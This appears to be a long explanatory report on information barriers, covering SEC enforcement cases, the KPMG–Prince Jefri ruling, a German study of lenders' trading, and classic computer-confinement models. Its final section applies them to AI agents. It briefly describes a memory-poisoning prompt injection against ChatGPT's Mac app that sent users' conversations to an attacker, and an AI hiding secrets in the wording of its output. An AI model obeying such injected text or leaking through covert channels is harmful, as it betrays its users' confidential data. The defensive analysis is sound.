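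According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Marathon Asset Management, L.P* (2024), Marathon's analysts began discussing a committee for a distressed foreign company in about August 2020. The committee hired a financial adviser, which signed a confidentiality agreement with the company in October and began to receive non-public information. The adviser was also sending reports to Marathon's analysts, who discussed strategy with the firm's trader. Marathon bought another €94 million of the company's bonds, at face value, between September and November 5, when it signed its own confidentiality agreement and stopped trading later that day.

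Marathon's barrier took effect on the day Marathon signed, but the risk had begun earlier, when the adviser started to handle confidential information. Marathon's written procedures mentioned creditors' committees as a reason to consider the watch list or restricted list, but did not require anyone to check how a committee's adviser kept confidential information separate from the analysis it sent to members. Before November 5, the adviser's reports included notes on their sources, and some described the information as public. The SEC did not find that confidential information had reached Marathon early or that Marathon had traded on it. It stated that it did not need to find an underlying violation, and Marathon settled without admitting or denying the findings.

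Mondaq (2024) reports that another adviser paid $1.8 million in August 2024 over similar risks. The adviser took part in lender groups while trading collateralised loan obligations, which are investments backed by pools of company loans. Confidential news about one borrower could affect the value of the whole pool, so a rule that covered only the borrower's own securities would leave out trades in these investments.

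The SEC took a third adviser, Silver Point, to court that December. The SEC (2024) alleged that a consultant who sat on a committee for Puerto Rico's defaulted bonds had received confidential information from a mediation. He allegedly spoke extensively with Silver Point's trading desk during that period without involving compliance, while the firm kept buying the bonds. The SEC dropped the case in April 2025, so the allegations remain untested.

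### KPMG's improvised wall

A court can find a barrier inadequate even when it looks thorough. The best-known British case was a lawsuit by a client, not an action by a regulator. Between 1996 and 1998 the accounting firm KPMG helped Prince Jefri of Brunei with major litigation. About 168 of its staff worked on his affairs and learned what he owned, where it was and how he held it. Within weeks of that work ending, Brunei's state investment agency asked KPMG to trace money that had left its funds while the prince was chairman, and KPMG accepted without asking him.

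The House of Lords' *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998) lists what KPMG did to protect the prince's information. It staffed the new project with people who said they held none of it, and gave the London team a locked-down room in a separate building. The project had its own file servers. KPMG deleted the electronic files from the prince's case, and its solicitors held the paper ones. Solicitors interviewed everyone on the new project, and all of them swore that they had no confidential information.

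KPMG's technical separation was, on paper, much stronger than the one the SEC alleged at Virtu. The Lords, then Britain's highest court, still stopped KPMG from continuing with the new project. Deleting files did not remove what people remembered, and many of those people were in the forensic accounting department that was supplying staff for the project. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) quotes Lord Millett contrasting the standing arrangements between separate departments in finance with a wall "established ad hoc" inside one department. He thought it very difficult to prevent someone from giving information away without realising it when so many staff rotated between projects.

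He also objected to KPMG's reliance on sworn statements from its staff. Accountancy Age quotes his view that a wall should be part of a firm's established structure and should not depend on statements sworn for the occasion. KPMG's evidence could not be complete either, because its solicitors could not trace 23 people who had worked for the prince and then left the firm.

Nobody had shown that any information had leaked, and the prince did not have to. Lord Hope explained that after a leak it may be very hard to prove how the information got out, who passed it on and what harm followed. According to The Independent's *Tuesday Law Report* (1999), the court would therefore act unless it was satisfied that there was no risk of disclosure. This test is far stricter than the American requirement of reasonable procedures.

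### Which failures better separation would fix

These cases involve five causes of failure, and stronger technical separation would have helped with some much more than others.

| Cause | Where it appeared | What stronger separation could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Shared system | Virtu's trade database (alleged) | Individual logins and role-based permissions would have kept traders out |
| Authorised person | Morgan Stanley's syndicate desk; the committee consultant at Silver Point (alleged) | Little, because these people needed the information for their work |
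| Missing log | Virtu (alleged) | Individual logins would have made a useful record possible, but someone still had to review it |
| Exception procedure | Morgan Stanley's unregistered blocks | Software could have held back deal details until compliance recorded the crossing, though it could not stop a phone call |
| Paper policy | Marathon | Little until the firm had decided which events should stop trading |

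KPMG only partly fits the table because the court acted on a risk. The court thought this risk came from authorised people, and the improvised procedures did not reassure it.

An AI assistant that priced block trades would need the same confidential information as the syndicate desk. If it could also write to investors, a gateway would have to detect hints in messages that looked ordinary.

### How far the cases can be trusted

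Enforcement cases are a poor guide to how often information barriers fail, because they include neither barriers that hold nor leaks that nobody notices. Virtu says the SEC learned of the weakness in its barrier because the firm disclosed it during an examination. A firm that did not disclose the same weakness might never have faced a case.

The number of cases also depends on how strict the regulator is. WilmerHale's *SEC Enforcement Actions Reflect Expanding Focus on Advisers' Policies and Procedures* (2024) observes that policies like those of the adviser in the August 2024 case had previously been enough to avoid action. Sidley thought the Virtu complaint arguably stretched section 15(g) beyond a 2011 case, in which the SEC had alleged that traders actually used customers' information. A run of new cases can therefore mean that the SEC has raised its standard while firms' barriers are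 no worse.

Most of the cases, with the clear exception of Morgan Stanley, also penalise weak controls without establishing misuse. In that case, the SEC's *Order Creating and Consolidating Fair Funds* (2024) set up a fund to compensate the sellers for leaks to outside investors, but it remains unknown whether the bank's own traders exploited what they heard. Misuse inside a firm does occur. Global Trading's *Virtu comes out swinging against the SEC* reports that ITG, a broker Virtu later bought, paid $20.3 million in a case where an undisclosed trading desk had used confidential client information. Measuring how common such misuse is would require trading data that includes firms no regulator has accused.

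## Do information barriers stop banks from trading on what they know?

German supervisors hold trading records for every bank with a German licence, not only those suspected of wrongdoing. In *Know Your Customer* (2023, last revised July 2026), Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber used these records to test whether confidential information that companies give their lenders reaches the lenders' own traders. They found that banks traded better in the shares of companies they lent to, especially just before news that surprised the market.

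Germany is a good place to study this question because companies there tend to have strong ties to one main bank, which may also trade their shares for its own profit. The American Volcker Rule bans this practice, called proprietary trading, for banks with insured deposits. The EU considered a ban but chose to rely on internal barriers.

A lender learns a lot about its borrowers. German law requires a bank to obtain financial information before it makes a loan, and loan contracts often require the borrower to report important changes in its business. Companies also ask their banks for funding before a takeover. Under article 9 of the Market Abuse Regulation, the bank may continue to trade a borrower's shares only if its barrier keeps this information from the traders.

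### Linking loans to trades

Outsiders cannot observe what a loan officer tells a trader, so Haselmann and colleagues looked for evidence of shared information in the banks' trades. They combined the German central bank's credit register, which shows how much each bank has lent to each company, with the market supervisor BaFin's record of every trade by a German-licensed bank. Nobody had linked the two for supervision before. The resulting data covers about 168 million trades by 47 banks in the shares of 618 companies between 2012 and 2017.

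They then compiled 39,994 corporate events, such as earnings reports, profit warnings and takeovers. An event counted as good news if the company's shares outperformed the German market index over the three days around it. A bank counted as a company's main lender if it was its largest lender or supplied at least a quarter of its loans.

For each bank and event, the study measures net purchases (shares bought minus shares sold) over the two weeks before the news. The unit is a basis point, here one hundredth of one percent of the company's shares. The main equation is

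net purchases = β₁L + β₂(L × G) + event effect + bank-and-industry effect + error,

where L is 1 if the bank is a main lender and G is 1 if the news is good. The event effect removes anything that influenced all banks alike, such as a rumour in the press. The bank-and-industry effect removes a bank's usual trading pattern in, say, chemical companies. What remains is how much more a main lender buys than one would otherwise expect, which is β₁ before bad news and β₁ + β₂ before good news.

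Before unscheduled announcements about earnings or dividends that moved the price by more than 2%, main lenders sold an extra 0.10 basis points of the company's shares if the news was bad (β₁ = −0.10) and bought an extra 0.21 if it was good (β₁ + β₂ = −0.10 + 0.31). For a company worth €2.2 billion, the average in the sample, 0.21 basis points is about €46,000 of shares. The figure is small partly because banks traded before only 19% of events, and the average includes the cases in which they did not trade.

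β₂ was only 0.03 across all events, including scheduled ones, and was also close to zero for unscheduled announcements that barely moved the price. Main lenders had the greatest advantage when the news was hardest to predict. Better analysis is an unlikely explanation, because it should have helped most before scheduled results, which anyone can prepare for. The lenders built their positions in the two weeks before the news and reversed them within about a month. The same pattern appeared before takeovers, most strongly when the borrower was the target or the seller.

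Haselmann and colleagues also counted what they call suspicious trades, in which a bank bought before good news and sold afterwards, or did the reverse for bad news. Random trading would produce this pattern in 25% of cases, and the average for all banks and all events was 25.7%. For surprises above 2%, the rate was 25.8% for banks that were not main lenders and 6.2 percentage points higher, about 32%, for main lenders.

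The extra profit came to roughly €400,000 per borrower per quarter. A stricter comparison looks at the same bank trading the same company's shares with and without the lending relationship. It gives about €800,000, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Main lenders had 11 such borrowers on average, so the lower figure implies about €4.4 million per bank per quarter. The banks lost a little money on average when trading other companies' shares.

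Five banks accounted for 83% of the lending relationships, so the results mostly describe a few large institutions. However, they hold when each bank is removed in turn, so they do not depend on any single one.

### Expertise or a leak

A bank that lends to carmakers probably employs people who understand carmakers, and its traders might do well in those shares without receiving any confidential information. The bank-and-industry effect controls for some of this expertise, but a bank could also have special knowledge of one company.

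Expertise of that kind should outlast a loan. While a bank was a company's main lender, β₂ was about 0.27, even when the comparison was with the same bank's trading in the same company at other times. After the relationship ended, it was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the margin of error on the second figure is wide enough to include an effect about as large as the first, so this test alone cannot rule out expertise as the explanation.

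The timing of new loans supports the same conclusion. Companies have to give a bank detailed information before it lends to them. In the quarter after a large new loan, the effect was more than three times as strong as in other quarters for the same bank and borrower.

The most telling test uses events that involve two companies. Suppose a bank lends to Acme, which is about to buy Bolt, and the bank does not lend to Bolt. The study found that the bank was then about 20 percentage points more likely to make a suspicious trade in Bolt's shares. The same banks had no advantage around Bolt's other events, although a bank that understood Bolt's business should have done well around those too. A bank that understood Acme might guess from public information that Acme would bid for Bolt, but it would struggle to guess in which fortnight. The test has only 742 observations, so the size of the effect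 is uncertain.

Together, these results make it unlikely that expertise explains the whole pattern. It is less clear whether the banks knew they were trading on borrowers' secrets. Haselmann and colleagues found no unusual trading before announcements that moved the price by more than 10%, and almost all the insider-trading prosecutions in BaFin's annual reports for those years involved moves of that size. Main lenders also tended to build their well-timed positions from many small trades. Haselmann and colleagues interpret both habits as attempts to avoid attention.

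The pattern could have more innocent explanations. The barriers may work better for the biggest secrets, because compliance staff are more likely to put those companies on a restricted list. Traders also commonly split orders to get a better price. But the study found the link between small trades and good timing even when it compared the same bank's trades in the same company's shares before and after the lending relationship changed. Traders want a good price regardless of that relationship, so price alone does not explain the link.

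Other traders seem to suspect that banks trade on what they learn as lenders. Buyers and sellers are anonymous on an exchange, but in a private deal each knows who the other is. In private deals, main lenders got worse prices for their borrowers' shares, by a little over a fifth of the usual gap between buying and selling prices. A counterparty who knows that a bank lends to a company can treat the bank's wish to trade as a hint that it has private information about the company.

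### How a risk limit can reveal a secret

Loan officers may talk to traders. Haselmann and colleagues also propose that information could cross the barrier through central risk management, without anyone breaking a confidence. International banking standards and German supervisory rules require a bank to manage its risks centrally, so one department has to see both the loans and the trading positions. Both sides of the barrier share this department, which sets the limits within which traders work.

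Suppose a bank's trading desk has sold a company's shares short, so it loses money if the price rises. The company tells the bank's loan officers in confidence that it is about to receive a generous takeover offer. The loan officers tell the risk department, which can see that the trading desk is about to lose a lot of money. The risk department is not allowed to tell the desk about the offer, but it can lower the limit on the desk's short position. To comply, the desk has to buy shares, and it does so just before the offer becomes public.

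In this example the secret has changed the bank's trading although the trader has learned nothing. A trader who wonders why the limit changed may learn something as well. How much depends on how often limits change for other reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has major news coming in 2% of weeks, and that the risk department cuts the limit in half of those weeks and in 5% of ordinary ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that news is coming, given a cut, is

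(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17.

The cut raised the trader's estimate from 2% to 17%. The trader can also guess which way the price will move, because a limit on short positions protects the bank against a rise. If the department cut limits in a quarter of ordinary weeks, the estimate would rise only to 4%, but traders would face many pointless restrictions.

Trading limits can reveal information in the same way as the trading assistant's refusals. A trader who gets higher limits for nine similar companies but not for a tenth can guess that something is happening at the tenth.

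Each of the risk department's options has a drawback. Setting limits without using private information would satisfy noninterference but defeat the purpose of managing risk centrally. If the department left the limit alone, the bank would take a loss that its own staff had foreseen. If it offset the position itself instead of changing the trader's limit, someone with the private information would be deciding on a trade, which insider-dealing law forbids. Cutting the limit would be more discreet, but the bank could still lose its article 9 protection because the risk department would arguably have influenced the trade.

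Haselmann and colleagues had no data on limits, so they tested the idea indirectly. If risk managers step in when a position is about to lose money, main lenders should trade most when they hold the wrong position. The table shows main lenders' extra net purchases, in basis points of the company's shares, in the two weeks before unscheduled news that moved the price by more than 2%.

| Bank's position 15 days before the news | Before good news | Before bad news |
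|---|---|---|
| Short (gains if the price falls) | +0.81 | +0.17 (not significant) |
| Long (gains if the price rises) | +0.16 | −0.25 |
| None | +0.04 (weakly significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

The largest figure is for banks that were short before good news, and the main sales before bad news came from banks that already owned the shares. Both patterns fit risk management, with banks reducing positions that were about to lose money. They also fit a direct leak, since a trader with a tip would close those positions first. Main lenders that already owned shares also bought more before good news, which a tighter risk limit cannot explain. Risk management is therefore a plausible route for the information but probably not the only one, and the study does not claim to have proved that it was used.

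From July 2016, Germany required banks with large trading businesses to move proprietary trading into a legally, organisationally and financially separate subsidiary, while risk management stayed central. The study found similar signs of informed trading before and after the reform. This is what one would expect if information reached traders through the risk department, which the reform left in place. But the reform was a weak test of separation, because the law had many exceptions, trading volumes hardly fell, and the data ends in 2017. ProMarket notes the irony that regulators pushed banks to centralise risk information after the 2008 financial crisis to make them safer.

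### Why other studies disagree

Earlier research gives no consistent answer. Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, used brokers' trading records to test whether investment banks' clients profit from the banks' connections to companies. They found little evidence of this for banks that advised on takeovers, managed share issues or made loans, and concluded that institutional investors are reluctant to use inside information "in traceable manners".

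The two studies differ mainly in whose trades they examine. A bank that tips off a client must trust an outsider with evidence of its own misconduct, whereas information that reaches its own trading desk stays inside the firm. The German data supports this explanation. Haselmann and colleagues found no significant effect when they repeated their test on trades for clients or on market making, where a bank stands ready to buy and sell for others. The effect came from trades that the banks had labelled as proprietary, so both studies may be right about the trades they cover.

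Investment funds that belong to a bank's group are an intermediate case. Massa and Rehman (2008), in *Information flows within financial conglomerates*, found that such funds bought more shares in companies that had just borrowed from the group's bank. Those holdings beat both the funds' other holdings in the same industry and similar shares by up to 1.6% a month. It was mostly funds near the bank that did this, so Massa and Rehman suspected informal channels such as personal acquaintance. Distance should matter much less for a risk limit, which can reach any office in the group.

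Takeover advice seems to produce a similar pattern. Newswise's *Protecting confidential information within a bank may not be compatible with profit* describes finance professor Tim Mooney's study of 3,846 mergers. Before the announcement, funds bought shares in over 22% of the target companies that their own group's bank was advising, compared with 2% of other targets. Part of this gap could arise if a bank's funds and its advisers favour the same industries. The German study used joint events to try to answer the same question about expertise.

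Much of the evidence for leaks comes from quarterly reports of what investors own. These reports don't show whether a fund bought the day before an announcement or the day after, so they can make innocent trades look informed. They can also miss informed trades. The main lenders in Germany built and reversed their positions within about six weeks, so many of those positions would have started and ended between two quarterly reports.

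Swedroe's *Conflicts Of Interest In Banks* summarises a study by Miguel Ferreira, Pedro Matos and Pedro Pires of 7,220 funds in 28 countries. Bank-affiliated funds did worse than their competitors, and more so when they held unusually large stakes in the bank's borrowers. This is hard to reconcile with the funds regularly receiving confidential information from the bank. A likely explanation is that they were serving the bank's interests, for instance by supporting the share price of a valued client. In that case, the barrier may have stopped confidential information from reaching the funds without stopping the lending side from influencing them.

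The two effects can also occur together. Berzins, Liu and Trzcinka (2013), in *Asset management and investment banking*, found that ownership by an investment bank lowered funds' risk-adjusted returns by 0.46 percentage points a year, but that returns were higher where the bank led loans to companies. A fund's overall return is a poor measure of leakage because losses from a conflict of interest can cancel out gains from leaked information.

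Results also vary by country. In *Asset Management within Commercial Banking Groups*, the full version of the 28-country study, American funds underperformed by less, and their performance was not linked to conflicts with the lending side. Stricter enforcement may be one reason, since Haselmann and colleagues describe the United States as historically quite aggressive in enforcing its insider-trading rules. It is therefore risky to apply the German results to American banks, which are also subject to the Volcker Rule.

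### From a pattern to a particular trade

In *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers*, Tuch (2014) proposed that regulators use statistics to rule out skill and coincidence as explanations for a financial group's unusual profits, but acknowledged that the method has limits.

The German figures are weak evidence about any single case. In 100 cases where a main lender traded both before and after a surprise, about 32 would look suspicious, but about 26 would look that way even without a lending relationship. A supervisor who picked one of the 32 at random would probably be looking at a lucky guess. A record that is too good over hundreds of events can justify inspecting a bank, but the inspectors would still need messages, access logs or changes in limits to find out how the information crossed the barrier.

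The German study also has no comparison group of banks without barriers, so it cannot measure how much the barriers stopped. The economist Ata Can Bertay, quoted by ProMarket, refers to "the ineffectiveness of ethical walls". ProMarket's own word, "imperfect", fits the evidence better, because traders who learned about every announcement in advance would have been right far more than 32% of the time. But even lenders do not hear about every announcement in advance, so the figure without barriers is unknown.

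## What have secrecy compartments and computer security shown about containment?

Governments also restrict the flow of information between their own staff. After a serious failure, they sometimes publish an inquiry that gives more detail than a settled enforcement case. In the early 1970s the US Air Force paid for research on turning secrecy rules into rules a computer could enforce, and engineers now apply much of the resulting theory to AI agents.

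### Clearance, need to know and compartments

A clearance is a government's judgement, after a background check, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. To open a file, a person with clearance must also need it for their work, a principle called need to know. Officials put the most sensitive files into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers, so two people with the same Top Secret clearance may have access to different material.

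Compartments make a file less likely to leak and limit the harm that one traitor or one mistake can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reader of a file has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak that year is about 5% with 50 readers (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) and over 99% with 5,000. A traitor in one compartment also can't hand over the contents of the rest. But these benefits shrink if some people can reach every compartment, as those who maintain the computers may be able to.

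### An airman on the night shift

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computers for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The job gave him access to the Pentagon's top-secret network. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation (S9691) Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), the FBI believed he began posting classified information in an online chat group as early as February 2022, first as retyped text and later as photographs of documents. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he pleaded guilty in 2024.

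Teixeira needed to keep the network running, but he did not need to read the intelligence on it. Many of his colleagues thought that anyone with a clearance and a login had approval to read whatever they could find. The Inspector General blamed this partly on official guidance, which usually defines need to know as a decision that the person holding the information makes about the person who wants it. That works for paper files, which a custodian hands over. On a shared network, a reader can open a document without asking anyone, so nobody makes the decision unless the software checks.

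Colleagues noticed Teixeira's behaviour on four occasions between the summer of 2022 and January 2023. One saw him copying from an intelligence product onto a sticky note. He was told to shred the note, but nobody checked what he had written or whether he destroyed it. Superiors later ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence but left his access unchanged, so the unit was relying on the obedience of the one person it had particular reason to doubt. Three people who knew they had a duty to report the details to security officials intentionally did not.

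The wing had other weaknesses. The three-person night crew's main job was to watch the air conditioning and answer the phones, and they could print large volumes of secret material without anyone noticing. The unit encouraged its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings to understand why their work mattered. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel (Defense One, 2023).

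Better engineering could have removed part of the risk. For example, encryption lets administrators move and back up files without being able to read them, although someone still has to control the keys.

### The cost of not sharing

The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001, complained instead that agencies shared too little information. In January 2000, the National Security Agency had information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers, but it had not distributed it and nobody asked for it. In other cases, information went out only through a compartmented channel, or someone asked for it and could not get it.

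The Commission objected that "need to know" assumes officials can predict who will need a piece of information. An analyst who doesn't know a clue exists will not request it, and the official who holds it may not realise it matters to anyone else. Incentives made this worse, because officials risked criminal or administrative penalties for sharing too much but none for sharing too little.

The Commission was studying a disaster that more sharing might have helped to prevent, so it had little reason to count the secrets that compartments had protected. It still wanted controls, but on access to particular data instead of a whole network. Agencies would separate the content of a report from the sources and methods behind it, so that many people could read the content. Anyone who needed more could ask, and the network would apply its rules and log the request. Teixeira's leak is poor evidence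 against this proposal, because his unit had wide access without adequate checks on what people read.

### No reading up, no writing down

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known formal model of military secrecy for the Air Force. It gives every file and every running program a security level, which consists of a classification c and a set K of categories, or compartments. A level (c, K) dominates another level (c′, K′) if

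c ≥ c′ and K ⊇ K′.

For instance, a Top Secret level for submarines does not dominate a Secret level for satellites, because the submarine level lacks the satellite category. Bell (1988), in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*, sets out three conditions, which in simplified form are:

- **No reading up.** A program may read a file only if the program's level dominates the file's level.
- **No writing down.** A program may write to a file only if the file's level dominates the program's level.
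- **Need to know.** A table of permissions must also list that program's access to that file.

The ban on writing down is the least obvious of these, since a person with a high clearance can be trusted to write an ordinary memo. Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, explains that a program able to read a secret file and write to an unclassified one might copy the secret across. The system would then base every later decision about the unclassified file on a false label. Lecture notes from Purdue University add that the rule restricts programs, not people. Users are trusted not to give secrets away outside the computer, but a program they run may be a Trojan horse, with hidden code that works for someone else. Users can still write the memo by working at a lower level, where their programs cannot open secret files.

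If applied strictly, the rules let information move only upwards, so nobody could release a declassified report. Bell therefore exempted "trusted subjects", which are programs shown not to mix information of different levels. A program that removes secret passages before publication would need this exemption, but the model can't be used to check whether it removes the right passages.

A critic later showed another limit with an imaginary system, "System Z", in which a single request lowers every file to the lowest level and gives every user every permission. All later accesses satisfy the three conditions, though the system no longer protects anything. Bell replied that the model had never been presented as covering all of security, and that a designer who disliked this outcome could add a rule against changing labels. This is fair, but it means a proof that a system obeys the model is only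 as useful as the labels and the controls on changing them.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without it passing that data to the program's owner. A customer using a tax calculator, for example, can complain about a wrong answer, but will usually see no sign that the program has leaked their income.

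Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three classes. Storage channels use anything the calculator can write to and its owner can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill, whose last digits could encode part of the customer's income. Covert channels are not meant to carry information at all. For instance, the calculator might alternate between heavy and light use of the processor while another program measures how fast the machine is running.

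Some storage channels are hard to recognise as storage. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading. Suppose the calculator may only read a certain file, and its owner's program may write to it. The calculator opens the file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. The owner's program tries to open the file for writing, and reads a 1 if it fails or a 0 if it succeeds. Two more files, opened and closed in the same way, act as clocks to keep the programs in step. The calculator can send any amount of data this way without writing anything.

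Giving the program no memory between uses and forbidding it to call any other program would be enough to confine it. Lampson thought this impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. His next best rule allows the program to call only programs that are trusted or confined in the same way, and the operating system has to be trusted. Letting the customer decide what goes into the remaining channels closes them. The customer would work out the bill from a published price list, as businesses do with purchase orders. The operating system would make the program's use of the machine match the customer's specification, slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads if necessary.

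Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to Purdue University lecture notes, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit how many bits a covert channel could carry.

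Whether guarding against covert channels is worthwhile depends on who might leak secrets. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out that a malicious user with a high clearance doesn't need covert channels to compromise secrets. Teixeira, for example, took documents home. Covert channels matter most when a hostile program has access to secrets and no easier way to send them out.

### Two oil companies and a bank

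Military secrecy levels do not fit a firm that advises competitors, because neither competitor's files are more secret than the other's. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash proposed a model in which the files an analyst may open depend on which ones they have already opened. The firm groups competing clients into conflict classes. An analyst may read about at most one company in each class, but is free to choose which one.

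Suppose the firm has files on two oil companies, A and B, and on a bank. Its analysts, Ann and Ben, have not yet read anything.

| Request, in order | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ann reads Oil A | Allowed | She has no history |
| Ann reads the bank's file | Allowed | The bank does not compete with Oil A |
| Ann reads Oil B | Refused | She has already read about its competitor |
| Ben reads Oil B | Allowed | He has no history |
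| Ben reads the bank's file | Allowed | The bank does not compete with Oil B |
| Ann writes to the bank's file | Refused | She could copy in Oil A's secrets, which Ben would then see |

If one analyst works for Oil A and a bank, and another works for Oil B and the same bank, the first could write Oil A's secrets into the bank's file and the second could read them there, without either opening a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore let analysts write to a company's file only if they cannot read confidential information about any other company.

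This closes the leak but makes the system awkward to use. Ann can't write to Oil A's file either, because she can read the bank's. An analyst who has read about two clients can no longer update the file of either one. Brewer and Nash let information flow freely once someone has disguised which company it concerns, but they assume this can be done and set aside the risk that readers will guess the company.

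Free choice can also leave a firm short of staff. If five analysts cover five competing carmakers and all happen to read about Oil A, none of them may read about Oil B. A firm using Bell and LaPadula's model could avoid this by assigning each analyst a permitted combination of files in advance. But if Ben fell ill and a manager wanted Ann to take over some of his clients, the manager would need to know what she had already read, which the model does not record. The firm must also keep a single reading history for each person, because if each program kept its own, Ann could read about both oil companies by using two programs.

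### How a trusted program lends its authority

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The directory also held the billing records.

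Customers could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in that directory and let it overwrite the bills, even though the customer had no such permission. Checking every request would not have prevented this, because the system had checked this one and approved it.

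The compiler was acting for both Tymshare and the customer, with permissions from each, but it could not specify which permissions to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. Customers would have to give the compiler a capability for their output file, so a customer without one for the billing file could not direct output there. Hardy worked for a company with its own capability-based system, so his report that such systems were smaller and fast deserves some caution, though his diagnosis of the compiler's problem does not depend on it.

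### OpenSSH

People use OpenSSH to log in to computers remotely. Its server needs very high privileges to check credentials and start sessions as different users, but it also has to process data from strangers before authenticating them. If all of this ran in one privileged program, a mistake in almost any part could give an attacker control of the machine.

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman describe how they divided the server. A small monitor keeps the privileges, while a separate process with very few permissions handles the incoming data. To check a password, that process sends a request to the monitor. An attacker who takes over the exposed process can send the monitor requests, but can't read the system's password file.

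The division would have stopped attackers from gaining full control through known flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some discovered after the designers built the division. Protection against these later discoveries is better evidence than protection against flaws already known at the time, because the designers could not have tailored the division to them.

Dividing a program does not protect against flaws in the code that still runs with full privileges. In 2024 Qualys' *The regreSSHion Bug* disclosed such a flaw in OpenSSH, which let an attacker without a login take full control of many Linux machines in their default configuration. Qualys described it as the first of its kind in OpenSSH in nearly two decades. That is a good record, though it is partly due to careful programming.

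### When an internal call becomes a request from an attacker

Dividing a program turns some of its internal calls into requests across a boundary. Inside a single program, a function that receives text labelled as 200 bytes long can reasonably rely on that length. After the division, an attacker may control the sending side. If the text is only 20 bytes long and the receiver reads 200, it may return 180 bytes of private data. The receiver also has to handle requests that arrive in the wrong order, such as a request to open a session before the password check.

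Engineers who divide existing software can easily miss such cases, because the code was correct when they started. Similarly, the debugging feature in Tymshare's compiler became dangerous only when the company let the compiler write in the system directory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this lesson to AI by assuming that the model may attack the mechanisms that confine it. Every interface the model can reach must therefore withstand hostile requests, just as an operating system must handle whatever a malicious program sends it.

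A boundary that accepts a few simple request types is easier to defend than one that accepts many complicated ones. For example, a password check that returns yes or no leaves much less room for error than a request to "run this file with these options", even if the two processes exchanging that request are strongly isolated.

### Spectre and the layer underneath

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of flaws in most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts doing it early. For example, if a program checks that a request is within the permitted range before reading from memory, the processor may do the read before the check has finished. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the result, so the program still gives the right answer. But the discarded work can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that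 stores recently used data. An attacker's program can time its own reads to find out what is in the cache, and from that infer secret data.

The program's check was correct, but information still leaked through a layer that the attacker and the victim shared. A proof that the software obeyed Bell and LaPadula's rules would not have revealed the leak, because those rules cover what programs read and write, not how long they take.

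The Multics operating system had a similar problem decades earlier, despite its rules against writing information to a lower security level. A program with access to secrets could signal to one without access by varying how much of the machine's resources it used, which the second program could detect by watching the clock. Multicians, a website about the history of Multics, notes that both programs were doing only what they were allowed to do. Giving programs a false time would have interfered with legitimate software and made the system more complex. After Spectre, browser makers accepted some of these drawbacks and made the clocks available to web pages less precise. They also moved more websites into separate processes, so that less private data would share memory with an attacker's code.

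### What carries over to AI systems

Much of this theory applies to AI agents because it does not depend on the confined program being well behaved. Lampson's calculator may be hostile, and any program in Bell and LaPadula's model may be a Trojan horse.

Lampson's requirement that a confined program have no memory may be easier for a language model to meet than for a person. The House of Lords doubted that KPMG's staff could put aside what they had learned about Prince Jefri. A model with fixed weights and an empty context window retains nothing from an earlier conversation. But many products add long-term memory because users want it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's app for Mac computers in which instructions hidden in a document or website could enter the app's stored memories. The app would then send the user's later conversations to the attacker.

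Lampson's remedy for leaks through legitimate channels works poorly for AI assistants. It requires the customer to work out the output in advance, which is possible for a bill but not for a memo that a bank wants an assistant to write. The memo's wording could easily encode the nine or so bits that identify a takeover target.

The rule against writing down can be enforced outside the model, but it becomes very restrictive. A language model mixes everything in its context window, and nobody can reliably trace which inputs influenced a given sentence. So it is safest to assume that anything the deal assistant writes may contain anything it has read. Once it has opened a takeover file, even a lunch invitation written in the same session has to carry the takeover's label.

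Girrens and Wang measured how much such labels reduce an AI agent's usefulness. They gave an agent Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules and matching rules for trustworthiness, which stop untrusted data from influencing actions that require trusted data. With the rules on, none of the attacks in one standard test succeeded, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53% to 29%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require acting on outside information, such as the account number on a supplier's invoice.

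The parts of classical systems also had a known purpose. OpenSSH's designers could list every request that the exposed process would need to make, because they had written its code. A phone app likewise requests a fixed set of permissions for a fixed set of tasks. An AI agent, however, receives its task in ordinary language, often with details missing, and may fill them in from documents it finds while working. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that permissions for agents have to change with the task, and that producing them reliably from a user's words is an unsolved research problem.

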